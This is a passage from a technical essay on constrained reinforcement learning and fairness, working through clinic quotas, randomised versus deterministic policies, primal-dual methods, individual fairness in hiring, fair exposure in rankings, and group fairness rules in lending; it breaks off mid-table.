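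In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give an example with more than one state. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. If the bonuses for the two sites are both below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and less than the required third at one or both sites. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, it never leaves that site. If both are 1, every policy is optimal. They argue that such problems are widespread, because a tie is unavoidable whenever the best policy that meets the constraints has to randomise.

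### How much randomness a quota needs

With n constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states, a result Szepesvári takes from Altman's book on constrained MDPs. The bound follows from the linear program, which has one balance equation for each state and one inequality for each constraint. A corner solution has at most as many non-zero entries as the program has equations and inequalities. Each visited state needs at least one of these entries, for the action the policy takes there, so at most n are left for additional actions.

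This can produce odd results. Suppose the clinic has three departments with equally many places. Giving a place to B instead of A costs 0.1 of benefit in dermatology, 0.4 in cardiology and 0.7 in surgery. The clinic could apply its quota to all places together or to each department separately:

| Department | Cost of a place for B | B's share, one quota overall | B's share, a quota in each |
|---|---|---|---|
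| Dermatology | 0.1 | 100% | 40% |
| Cardiology | 0.4 | 20% | 40% |
| Surgery | 0.7 | 0% | 40% |
| Average benefit lost per place | | 0.06 | 0.16 |

With a single quota, the clinic needs a lottery only in cardiology, and it admits no one from A to dermatology and no one from B to surgery. It keeps its promise to B as a group, but a member of B who needs an operation gets nothing from that promise. Separate quotas fix this, but the clinic gives up nearly three times as much, and with three constraints it needs three lotteries.

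### When the right lottery depends on who turns up

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so a designer who has found it doesn't need to know how often the agent starts in each state. A constrained MDP may have no such policy. Szepesvári gives an example with a main reward and a constraint reward, where the expected return under the constraint reward must be at least 0. The agent starts on the left with probability β and on the right otherwise, and only the first step counts. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1 under both rewards. On the left, staying earns 0 under both, while moving right earns 1 under the main reward and −1 under the constraint reward.

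If p is the probability of staying on the left, the main return is 1 − βp and the constraint return is 1 − 2β + βp. The agent should stay as rarely as the threshold permits, so for β above one half the best choice is

p = (2β − 1)/β

If the agent starts on the left 60 per cent of the time, it should stay there with probability ⅓. If it starts there 80 per cent of the time, the probability rises to ¾.

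The clinic would face the same problem if only members of B turned up on some mornings. If this happens on 20 per cent of mornings, B needs only a quarter of the places on the other mornings. If it happens on 40 per cent or more, B needs no places on the other mornings. A program that learned its lottery from last year's applicants could therefore break the promise this year, even though every benefit is the same.

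### Why deterministic policies are hard to find

Some organisations would rather not use lotteries. Szepesvári mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability, and a clinic that has to justify a refusal may well prefer a fixed rule. If it insists on a policy that is both deterministic and stationary, it can meet the quota only by serving B every day, and the average benefit falls from 0.84 to 0.6. Lowering the quota widens the gap. With a quota of 1 per cent, the lottery yields 0.996 and the deterministic policy still yields 0.6.

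In larger problems it can be hard even to discover whether a suitable deterministic policy exists. Feinberg proved in 2000 that this question is NP-hard, by turning a known hard problem into a constrained MDP. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Let each point be a state and each outgoing road an action, and pay a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves its starting point. A deterministic policy that returns after m steps has a return of

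1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ)

With four points and a discount factor of ½, a full tour returns 16/15. A loop of three points returns 8/7, a loop of two returns 4/3, and a policy that never comes back returns 1. One threshold can require a return of at least 16/15, and a second, on the negative of the reward, can cap the return at 16/15. A deterministic policy meets both if and only if it is a Hamiltonian cycle, so anyone who could quickly tell whether such a policy exists could quickly solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

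The proof doesn't apply to policies that randomise. A policy that follows a two-point loop with probability 0.2 and otherwise never comes back to its starting point also has a return of 16/15, so meeting the thresholds no longer proves that a tour exists. Allowing randomisation turns the search for a policy back into a linear program. However, Feinberg also showed that, even with randomisation, checking feasibility is NP-hard when the constraints have different discount factors.

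Approximation makes deterministic policies more practical. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) presents an algorithm that efficiently computes near-optimal deterministic policies for several types of constraint, but it handles only one constraint at a time. With two or more, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) therefore lets the policy exceed each budget by a small amount ε. For a fixed number of constraints, its algorithm then runs in polynomial time and finds a policy worth at least as much as the best one that stays within budget. This should suit a clinic that would accept reserving 39.9 per cent of its places instead of 40.

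Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use a simpler heuristic. They start with the safest policy and gradually increase the weight on the main return until the policy breaks the constraint. In the one-department clinic, this search would stop at "always serve B". With three departments, it would give B all of dermatology and cardiology, losing 0.17 per place instead of 0.06. The loss shrinks as the number of departments grows. With a hundred departments of equal size, the clinic would only have to round B's share up to the next whole percentage point.

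### Rotas, running totals and slack quotas

The clinic can also avoid a lottery by taking turns. A policy that depends on the date can be deterministic and still give B some of the places, but with discounting, turns may not produce exactly 40 per cent. In a problem with one state and two actions, turns can produce every share from 0 to 1 if and only if the discount factor is at least ½.

The clinic's choice on the first day limits B's final share, which must lie between 0 and γ if the clinic serves A, and between 1 − γ and 1 if it serves B. These ranges cover everything from 0 to 1 only if γ ≥ 1 − γ, which means γ ≥ ½. When that holds, the clinic can always choose whom to serve first so that the target remains achievable. If the target is x, the target for the remaining days becomes x/γ after serving A and (x − 1 + γ)/γ after serving B. The clinic repeats the choice every day, and since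 the days still to come carry less and less weight, the share converges to the original target.

With γ = 0.9, the clinic can serve B whenever the current target is at least 0.4 and A otherwise. The rota then begins B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, B, A. With γ = 0.3, no rota gives B a share between 30 and 70 per cent. The best rota that keeps the promise serves B on the first day and A from then on, which yields 0.72 instead of 0.84.

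If the state includes the date, a Markov reward can make the rota the only optimal policy. But the designer has to work out the rota before she can write that reward, which leaves little for the program to determine.

A quota that holds only in expectation also allows the clinic to shut out one group entirely. On its opening day, the clinic could toss a weighted coin that gives every place to B forever with probability 0.4, or to A forever with probability 0.6. B's expected share would be 40 per cent and the expected benefit would be 0.84. To rule this out, the clinic can require that B never fall far behind.

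*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies requirements of this kind, where an accumulated cost must stay within a budget at every moment and with certainty. Suppose the cost is B's undiscounted shortfall, which grows by 0.4 when the clinic serves A and falls by 0.6 when it serves B, and the budget is 0.8. If the clinic serves A whenever the budget allows, it repeats the pattern A, A, B, A, B indefinitely. B gets two places in every five, and the clinic doesn't need to choose at random.

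McMahan and Zhu prove that randomising never helps under such a constraint. If a policy randomises between two actions, both must be safe, or the policy could break the budget, so it can always take the more valuable one instead. The policy does need a record of the accumulated cost. Without the shortfall, the program can't determine whether it may serve A, and McMahan and Zhu show that ignoring the past can make a policy arbitrarily bad. Once the state includes the shortfall and the program may choose only safe actions, the problem is an ordinary MDP with an ordinary reward.

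In the clinic the shortfall takes only five values, so the record is small, but in general it can be enormous. In the knapsack problem, a thief sees one item a day and must take it or leave it, with a sack that holds a limited weight. This constrained problem has only one state and two actions, but it is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu's method stays efficient when the costs can be written with only a few digits.

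The lottery is also unnecessary if the quota is slack, meaning that the best policy would meet it anyway. If serving B yielded 1.1 instead of 0.6, the program would serve B every day without any quota, and the multiplier would be zero. The earlier version of the clinic, in which only B turns up on half the mornings, doesn't need a lottery either, because the program can serve A on the others.

### An entropy bonus makes the quota the only optimum

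Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus for unpredictability, usually to make the agent explore. The bonus is a weight τ times the entropy of the policy, which for the clinic is

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

The entropy is zero if the program always serves the same group and greatest if it serves each half the time. With this addition, the program maximises

1 − 0.4x + λx + τH(x)

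Setting the slope to zero gives

λ − 0.4 + τ ln((1 − x)/x) = 0

At x = 0.4 the logarithm is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. A fixed bonus of λ = 0.4 − 0.405τ therefore makes the 40 per cent share optimal, and since the entropy curve bends downwards everywhere, no other share does as well. For τ = 0.1, the bonus for serving B is about 0.36. (The old bonus of 0.4 would now give B half the places.)

This is consistent with the earlier finding that no Markov reward singles out the fair policy, because the entropy bonus isn't a Markov reward. The bonus is equivalent to adding τ ln(1/π(a)) to the program's reward for taking action a, where π(a) is the probability with which it chose that action. With τ = 0.1, a program that serves B with probability 0.4 gets about 0.09 extra for doing so, while one that always serves B gets nothing extra, even though both have given the same place to the same patient.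 A reward on states and actions can't reproduce this difference, because it depends on what else the program might have done.

The method also has drawbacks. If τ is small, the share is very sensitive to the bonus. An error of 0.01 in λ moves B's share by about 2 percentage points when τ is 0.1, but by about 24 points when τ is 0.01. If τ is large, the program randomises where the clinic would rather it didn't. In the version with three departments and one overall quota, τ = 0.1 requires a bonus of about 0.31. B then gets 89 per cent of the places in dermatology, 29 per cent in cardiology and 2 per cent in surgery, and the average loss rises from 0.06 to 0.073.

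### Learning the multiplier

So far the designer has known the benefits. Usually she doesn't, and has to find the multiplier while the program learns. The common method is to raise it when B's share is too low and lower it when the share is too high:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(0.4 − x))

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". Methods that update the policy and the multiplier in turn are called primal-dual.

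Suppose η is 0.1, λ starts at 0.35, and the program always adopts the best policy for the current λ. It serves A twice, and λ rises to 0.39 and then 0.43. It then serves B, and λ falls to 0.37. It serves A again, λ rises to 0.41, it serves B, and λ returns to 0.35. Over these five rounds the program has served B twice, which is exactly the required share. But when training stops, the policy in force will be either "always serve A" or "always serve B".

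Szepesvári argues that much of the literature makes this problem worse by updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which gives the policy time to reach an extreme before the multiplier reacts. He recommends updating the multiplier faster than the policy, so that any shortfall raises the multiplier at once and pushes the policy back. In his simulation, which also has one state and two actions, only the slowly changing quantity settled. He knew of no complete proof that his version works, and even there he found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying.

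Other methods damp the swings directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 proposal by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that borrows from control engineering and makes the multiplier respond to the violation's current size and rate of change. The augmented Lagrangian method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. If the clinic subtracts (c/2)(x − 0.4)² from its Lagrangian, the best share for a given λ is 0.4 + (λ − 0.4)/c, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. The share then changes gradually with λ and equals 40 per cent when λ is 0.4. Like the entropy bonus, the squared term depends on the share itself and can't be part of a Markov reward.

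*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this approach, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for constraints that apply in each state separately. The second paper criticizes a single multiplier because it imposes the same penalty in every state. One overall quota left B without any places in surgery for the same reason.

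### Average policies and final policies

Most guarantees for primal-dual methods concern the average of all the policies that training produced, known as the mixture policy. To use it, the clinic would have to store every policy and draw one at random. Drawing afresh for every place gives the 40 per cent lottery, while drawing once and keeping the result gives the coin toss on opening day. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, consider the mixture policy unsuitable where safety matters, since any single policy in it may badly violate the constraints.

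They look for guarantees about the last iterate, the policy that training ends with. Their method uses an entropy bonus, so each value of the multiplier has exactly one best policy. A small change in the multiplier therefore no longer switches the program from one group to the other. In a test with one state and two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the optimum with no constraint violation.

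Their theory also bounds how long this takes. For a simple version that updates the policy once each time the multiplier changes, the number of updates needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³·⁵, so halving the error could take about 11 times as many updates. An earlier method, which handled only one constraint, had a bound of 1/ε⁶, under which halving the error could take 64 times as many. It also required every state to have some chance of being the starting state. These are worst-case bounds and may be a poor guide to typical speed, but they show that a program can learn a constrained lottery as a single policy.

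Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and use it. They add the multiplier to the state, train a policy to choose the best action for each value of the multiplier, and keep updating the multiplier after training ends. The clinic's program would then go on serving A, A, B, A, B. The multiplier acts as a memory of how far B has fallen behind, much like the running shortfall in the anytime constraint.

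They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the long-run average meets every threshold with probability one, which is stronger than meeting it in expectation. The average benefit falls short of the best possible by at most a fixed multiple of the step size. For the clinic with η = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.018. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs. The guarantee covers only the long run, so B might wait a long time for its turn if the step size is large or the environment moves slowly.

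### Constraints in an adaptive clinical trial

Medical researchers face a similar choice between penalties and constraints when they test a new treatment. In a conventional trial, half the participants get each treatment, so many receive the worse one. A response-adaptive trial uses the results so far to decide which treatment the next participant gets. This helps the participants, but if nearly everyone ends up on one treatment, doctors may not learn which is better for later patients.

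*Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) treats such a trial as a constrained MDP. The state records how many participants have had each treatment and how many of them recovered. The action is the probability of giving the next participant the standard treatment, and the objective is the expected number of recoveries. One constraint limits the chance of reporting a difference between the treatments when there is none, and another sets a minimum chance of detecting a real difference.

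These constraints need an extra step because each is about a different hypothetical world. The first assumes that the treatments are equally good, and the second that one is better by some margin. The problem is still linear. The probability of any particular sequence of recoveries depends only on the final counts, so one can calculate how much more or less likely each state would be in the hypothetical world and reweight the occupancy measure by that ratio.

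Baas and colleagues prefer constraints to penalties because adding a constraint can only shrink the set of permitted policies, whereas a penalty's effect is hard to predict. The clinic's table shows an extreme case, where raising the bonus from 0.39 to 0.41 gives B all the places instead of none. Baas and colleagues' procedure did significantly better than an established adaptive design when they constrained only the two error rates, and slightly better when they also constrained the accuracy of the estimated treatment effect.

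## Candidates of nearly equal merit

A firm uses a program to hire from eleven candidates, whose merit scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The firm can hire any number of them, and the reward for each hire is the candidate's score minus 0.5. A program that maximises this reward hires everyone above 0.5 and rejects everyone below it. Either decision is optimal at exactly 0.5, so suppose the program rejects that candidate. The candidate with 0.6 is then certain to get a job and the candidate with 0.5 is certain not to, although their scores differ by only 0.1, the smallest gap between any two candidates.

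A rule that never randomises gives each candidate a hiring probability of 0 or 1. If it hires some candidates and rejects others, two candidates next to each other on the scale must get opposite decisions. Moving the cut-off only changes where this happens. For the hiring probability to change gradually along the scale, the firm needs to use probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Similar people, similar chances

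Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition that rules out such jumps. Their principle, now known as individual fairness, is that people who are similar for the task at hand should face similar distributions over outcomes. It needs a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 for people who are alike to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. A rule M gives each person x a distribution M(x) over outcomes, and it is fair if, for every pair,

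D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)| measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. With only two outcomes, D is the difference between the two people's chances of being hired.

Let the distance between two of the eleven candidates be the difference between their scores. Neighbours are then 0.1 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 0.1. Under a deterministic rule, chances can differ only by 0 or 1, so neighbours must get the same decision. The second candidate must therefore get the same decision as the first, the third the same as the second, and so on up to the eleventh. The firm could give the best and worst candidates opposite decisions if they were the only two, but the nine candidates with scores between theirs rule this out.

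Finding the best fair rule is a linear program. If candidate i has score mᵢ and hiring probability pᵢ, the firm should

maximise Σ pᵢ (mᵢ − 0.5)

subject to

−0.1 ≤ pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ ≤ 0.1 for every pair of neighbours

0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1

Constraints on neighbours are enough here because the differences add up along the scale. In general the program needs a constraint for every pair of people, but Dwork and colleagues show that its size is still polynomial in the number of people and outcomes.

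We can solve it by pairing the best candidate with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. The first pair contributes 0.5 × (p₁₁ − p₁), the second 0.4 × (p₁₀ − p₂), and so on, so each gap should be as wide as the condition allows. The only way to do this is to hire each candidate with a probability equal to their score.

| Rule | Individually fair? | Expected value to the firm |
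|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone above 0.5 | No | 1.5 |
| Hire everyone, or no one | Yes | 0 |
| Hire with probability equal to the score | Yes | 1.1 |

If the firm has exactly one job, the probabilities must also add up to 1. The best fair rule gives the top four candidates chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the others none. The expected score of the person hired is 0.9, compared with 1 if the firm takes the best candidate.

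As with the clinic's quota, no Markov reward makes either lottery the only optimum. Thresholds on expected returns can enforce the condition if the same files arrive whatever the program decides. Each hiring probability is then linear in the occupancy measure, and two thresholds for each of the ten pairs of neighbours are enough. Thresholds may not be enough if hiring someone changes who applies next, for instance because new employees recommend their friends. A hiring probability is the share of time spent hiring in a state divided by the share of time spent in that state, and in this case both shares depend on the policy. The difference between two such ratios isn't linear in the occupancy measure, so in general no list of thresholds can express the requirement, and the designer has to restrict the policy directly.

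### Six job seekers in a ranking

Many programs rank people rather than accept or reject them, and the ranking has the same effect as a cut-off. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes a website that ranks six software engineers for employers. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means 77 per cent of the employers who search would find that person relevant. Sorting by relevance is best for employers, and it puts all the men above all the women.

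Employers look less at people further down the list. A standard assumption is that position j gets exposure 1/log₂(1 + j), which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.36 for the sixth. The men then average 0.71 and the women 0.39. That is 45 per cent less exposure for an average difference in relevance of 0.03. (The paper puts the gap at 30 per cent, but its own formula gives 45.)

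No fixed ranking gives both groups the same exposure. Whichever group has the first position gets at least 12 per cent more than the other, even if its other two members come last. Singh and Joachims therefore choose a lottery over rankings. Six people can be ranked in 720 ways, but the program doesn't need a separate probability for each. It only needs the 36 probabilities Pᵢⱼ that person i appears at position j. These form a doubly stochastic matrix, meaning that every row and every column adds up to 1, since each person has one position and each position one person. If uᵢ is a person's relevance and vⱼ the exposure of a position, the expected quality of the ranking is

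Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

and person i's expected exposure is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ. Both are linear in P, so finding the best ranking with equal average exposure for men and women is another linear program.

The website can't show anyone a matrix of probabilities, so it has to turn the matrix back into actual rankings. A theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann guarantees that this is always possible. Here is a small example with three people:

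| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

We start with any ranking whose three cells are all above zero, such as Ada, Ben, Cleo. Its smallest cell is 0.3, so we give that ranking a probability of 0.3 and subtract 0.3 from each of its three cells. Repeating this with what is left gives Ben, Ada, Cleo a probability of 0.4 and Ada, Cleo, Ben the remaining 0.3. Each step reduces at least one more cell to zero, so the procedure always ends. For six people, it never needs more than 26 rankings.

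For the six engineers, one optimal solution is a coin toss between two rankings that alternate men and women, one starting with a man and the other with a woman. Equal exposure lowers discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the usual measure of ranking quality, from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or about 0.4 per cent. (The scores used here are slightly higher than in the original example, but the gaps between them are the same.) This is weaker evidence than it appears that fairness has little effect on ranking quality, because the candidates are so similar that even the worst possible ranking, which reverses the order, would lose only 1.5 per cent.

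A fixed bonus fails here as it did in the clinic. Adding 0.03 to the women's relevance makes eight rankings equally good, including one that puts a man first in every pair.

Equal exposure ignores relevance. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same coin toss would still be optimal, even though every second person on the list would be nearly useless to employers. Singh and Joachims also try making each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance, which in the original example gives the women about 96 per cent of the men's exposure. This reduces the ranking's usefulness to employers less than equal exposure does, but it is sometimes impossible. Two people with relevance 0.9 and 0.1 would need exposure in a ratio of nine to one, but the second position always gets 63 per cent as much as the first.

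Group constraints also do not solve the original problem within each group. In the alternating lottery, the first man gets more than twice the exposure of the third, although their relevance differs by only 0.02. To prevent this, the designer can treat each person as a group of one. *Equity of Attention* (2018), by Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, takes this individual approach across a series of rankings, keeping each person's accumulated attention roughly proportional to their accumulated relevance. This method has to keep track of past rankings, whereas Singh and Joachims draw rankings at random. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the lottery to sites that show only the first few results.

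### When nobody knows who is better

Relevance scores are estimates, and a gap of 0.01 may be noise. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) defines fairness with this uncertainty in mind. The program first estimates a probability distribution over everyone's true merit. A ranking is fair if, for every k, each person's chance of appearing in the top k is at least the probability that they belong there. Suppose two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, and the first is the better one with probability 0.55. A fair program puts the first applicant on top 55 per cent of the time. A policymaker can also ask for partial fairness. At half strength, the second applicant needs to be on top only 22.5 per cent of the time.

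A fully fair ranking is easy to construct. The program draws a merit score for each person from the distribution and sorts people by those scores, a method called Thompson sampling. For partial fairness, it could mix this ranking with the ordinary one, but a linear program like the one for the engineers does better.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, a public set of 100,000 film ratings. They ranked 40 films at a time, using a tenth of the ratings so that the merit of each film remained uncertain. Full fairness lowered ranking quality by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 per cent under the most extreme settings they tried, a drop they note the industry would consider substantial. The loss was small partly because uncertain estimates also make the ordinary ranking worse. They then built a system that recommended papers to people attending a large data-mining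 conference in 2020, and gave half of its users the fairer rankings. They conclude that in both settings a high level of fairness made the rankings only slightly less useful to users. Films and conference papers are low-stakes, though, and users can scroll past a poor suggestion, which an employer with one job to fill can't do.

In one of Singh and colleagues' own examples, full fairness greatly reduces the expected merit of the person recommended. Suppose a website can recommend one candidate. It knows of someone with merit 1, and of ten candidates from a group it knows little about. One of the ten has merit 1.01 and the others have merit 0, but the website can't tell which is which. The person it knows is certainly not the best, so a fully fair program never recommends that person. It picks one of the ten at random, so the expected merit falls from 1 to 0.101, and nine times out of ten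 the employer gets someone who can't do the job. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the website now has a strong reason to learn more about the ten.

The example works because this definition depends only on who is better, not by how much. For the same reason, the definition doesn't address the firm's original problem. If the eleven candidates' scores are exact, the fair ranking is the order of merit, and a gap of 0.1 can decide the outcome. Under Dwork and colleagues' definition, a small gap limits the difference in treatment even when the gap is known exactly.

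### Fairness while the program is still learning

Individual fairness has the opposite weakness, because it can allow a firm to favour worse candidates. If the firm hired each candidate with probability 1 minus their score, the worst would be certain of a job and the best would have no chance. The rule would still satisfy individual fairness, since the hiring probabilities of candidates with neighbouring scores would differ by only 0.1.

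Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, use a meritocratic definition that forbids this. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At every step of learning, and with high probability, the program must satisfy

if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then P(a) ≥ P(a′)

where P is the probability with which it chooses each action. It may therefore never favour an action over one with a higher long-term reward, and it must give equally good actions equal chances. The definition uses long-term reward because a firm may have good reason to accept a short-term loss, for example to recruit from a new pool whose members need training.

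A policy that maximises reward by always taking the best action meets this requirement, as long as it chooses evenly between actions that tie. The requirement even allows a cut-off, where the better action gets all the probability however small its advantage. It is harder to meet during learning, because it also applies to every decision a program makes before it knows which actions are better.

Suppose the firm recruits each month from its usual pool or from a new one. Every month is worth 0.5 until the firm has used the new pool for 19 months in a row. By then the workforce has changed completely, and each further month with the new pool is worth either 1 or 0.5. A single month with the usual pool puts the firm back at the start. If the new workforce is no better, the two pools are equally good throughout, and the firm must choose between them with equal probability. The firm can't rule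 out that case until it has seen how the new workforce performs, so it has to choose by a fair coin toss every month until the new pool comes up 19 times in a row. This takes 1,048,574 months on average, or about 87,000 years, whereas a firm free to experiment would find out in 19 months.

Each additional stage doubles the wait. Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of states like this one to prove that, with n states and k actions, any fair learner may need a number of steps proportional to kⁿ before it performs well, while ordinary algorithms need only a polynomial number. Letting the program slightly favour a worse action doesn't help much. If the two probabilities may differ by 0.1, the firm still needs about 190,000 months.

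A more useful relaxation forbids favouring an action only if it is worse by more than a margin α. The firm may then choose freely between pools of nearly equal merit. Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this requirement throughout learning. In an unfamiliar state it acts at random until it can estimate the long-term reward of every action. It then discards the actions that are clearly worse and uses the rest either to earn reward or to reach other unfamiliar states. The time it needs is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in 1/(1 − γ), and they prove that the exponential dependence is unavoidable. With two actions, the exponential factor is about 1,000 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 10³⁰ for 0.99, so the method is practical only for fairly short-sighted programs.

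Neither a reward nor a constraint on the program's final policy can express this requirement. Two programs can reach the same fair policy after treating applicants quite differently during training. Jabbari and colleagues argue that overlooking unfairness during training could badly mistreat the people the program learns from, especially if learning never stops. That seems right for hiring, where a rejected applicant gains nothing from the program's later improvement. But the exact version of their rule protects applicants by making the firm choose at random for so long that it hardly learns anything, which hurts the better candidates as well as the firm.

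### Who decides how similar two people are

Dwork and colleagues call the need for a distance one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or a civil-rights organisation to propose it, not the firm. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says that such a measure is not simple for policymakers to define. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) asks what "similar" means and mentions Ilvento's proposal to rely on a human arbiter. Comparing people one pair at a time is a lot of work, since eleven candidates make 55 pairs and a thousand make 499,500. Dwork and colleagues leave open how few of these comparisons a panel of experts would have to make.

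Even if people agreed on how to rank the candidates, they would also have to agree on the scale of the distances between them, because the scale determines how much randomness the firm has to accept. If the regulator doubles all the distances between the eleven candidates (up to the maximum of 1), hiring probabilities can rise by 0.2 per step, and the firm's expected value increases from 1.1 to 1.4. If neighbours are a full unit apart, the original cut-off is individually fair.

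Singh and colleagues avoid the distance by asking only how likely one person is to be better than another. They admit that this moves the moral judgment into the probability distribution, but think it is easier to inspect there. An admissions officer who believes that tutoring inflates rich applicants' test scores could quietly subtract some points. Singh and colleagues would prefer the officer to state how likely each level of merit is, given the score and the family's wealth, so that others can dispute it. This is an improvement only if people agree on what merit is. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) objects that research on fair ranking has not clearly defined what it means to deserve exposure, and has used relevance instead. For the six engineers, relevance is the share of employers who find a person suitable. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the gap of 0.03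 could arise because 3 per cent of employers are biased against women. Giving exposure in proportion to relevance would then pass that bias on.

### Whether a lottery is less arbitrary than a cut-off

Under the firm's lottery, a candidate with a score of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of rejection, and could fairly question what that rejection has to do with merit. The objection is stronger if the firm hires a candidate with a score of 0.3 on the same day. If the firm makes a separate draw for each candidate, the chance of both outcomes is 6 per cent.

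The firm can prevent the second outcome by picking the cut-off at random from the ten values 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, and hiring everyone above it. Each candidate's chance still equals the score, so the rule is individually fair and worth just as much to the firm, but nobody is rejected while a weaker candidate is hired. The two neighbours on either side of the cut-off still get opposite decisions every time, but neither could have known beforehand where it would fall.

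This doesn't work when there is only one job, because the fair rule then requires the firm to pass over the best candidate 60 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues concede that tossing a coin for a single position is fair only ex ante, but they still prefer it to a fixed rule. In their view, choosing a grade average of 3.91 over one of 3.90 is essentially a random choice that the employer finds easy to defend. That argument is convincing when the gap is noise, but less so when the firm knows that one candidate is better. The case for a lottery then depends on the reasons for giving people chances, discussed in the kidney case.

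Randomising works better for rankings because the website draws again for each user. Over many searches, two similar engineers get similar exposure in fact as well as in expectation. Outsiders can also check that the draw is fair. If the website tosses a fair coin between its two rankings for each of 10,000 users, there is about a 95 per cent chance that a woman will come first for between 4,900 and 5,100 of them.

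## Lending under group fairness rules

A bank uses credit scores to decide on loan applications from two groups, A and B. The usual fairness rules compare the groups' average treatment, so they don't protect any particular pair of applicants. Demographic parity, from the hiring case, requires the same approval rate in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that this rule forbids even a perfect predictor if one group repays more often. It also lets a bank pick good borrowers in one group and bad ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They proposed instead equal opportunity, which requires the same approval rate among applicants who would repay, and equalised odds, which also requires the same rate among those who would default.

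Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it, so this year's approvals affect who applies next year and with what scores. This makes group fairness rules harder to write as constraints and means they can harm the disadvantaged group.

### Which approval rates are linear

In terms of the occupancy measure, group A's approval rate is

Σ ν(s, approve) / Σ ν(s, a)

where both sums cover the states in which someone from A applies, and the lower one covers both decisions. As with the hiring probabilities in the last section, each sum is linear but their ratio isn't. A minimum rate still causes no trouble. "Approve at least 60 per cent of A" means that approvals minus 0.6 times applications must not fall below zero. The bank can give a reward of 0.4 for approving someone from A and −0.6 for rejecting someone from A, with a threshold of 0. This works even if the bank's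 policy affects how many people apply.

Equality between the groups is linear only if the policy can't change the number of applications. Suppose that satisfied customers in group A come back for more loans and tell their friends, while B always files 100 applications:

| Policy | Approvals in A | Approvals in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Generous | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
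| A coin toss between the two, on average | 85 of 125 (68%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The coin toss's expected returns are the averages of the other two policies' returns, so it meets every threshold that both of them meet. No list of thresholds can therefore accept the two equal policies and exclude the unequal coin toss, so a standard constrained MDP cannot require the two rates to be exactly equal. The same arithmetic applies over time. A bank that is cautious one year and generous the next treats the groups equally in each year, but over the two years it approves 68 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B.

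In small problems, the bank can avoid this difficulty by choosing a common rate c in advance, because "A's rate is c" and "B's rate is c" are both linear constraints. It can then solve one linear program for each of many values of c and keep the best solution.

For equal opportunity, the bank weights each application by the probability ρ(s) that the applicant would repay:

Σ ν(s, approve) ρ(s) / Σ ν(s, a) ρ(s)

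Now the denominator is the number of creditworthy applicants, which past loans can change even if the same people apply every year. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) writes both rules as ratios of "supply" (the loans) to "demand" (the people counted as needing a loan).

### Why equalised odds can require a lottery

Even in a single round of lending, the best policy under equalised odds may have to randomise. Suppose that credit scores predict repayment better in group B than in group A:

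| Cut-off | Defaulters approved | Repayers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 80% |
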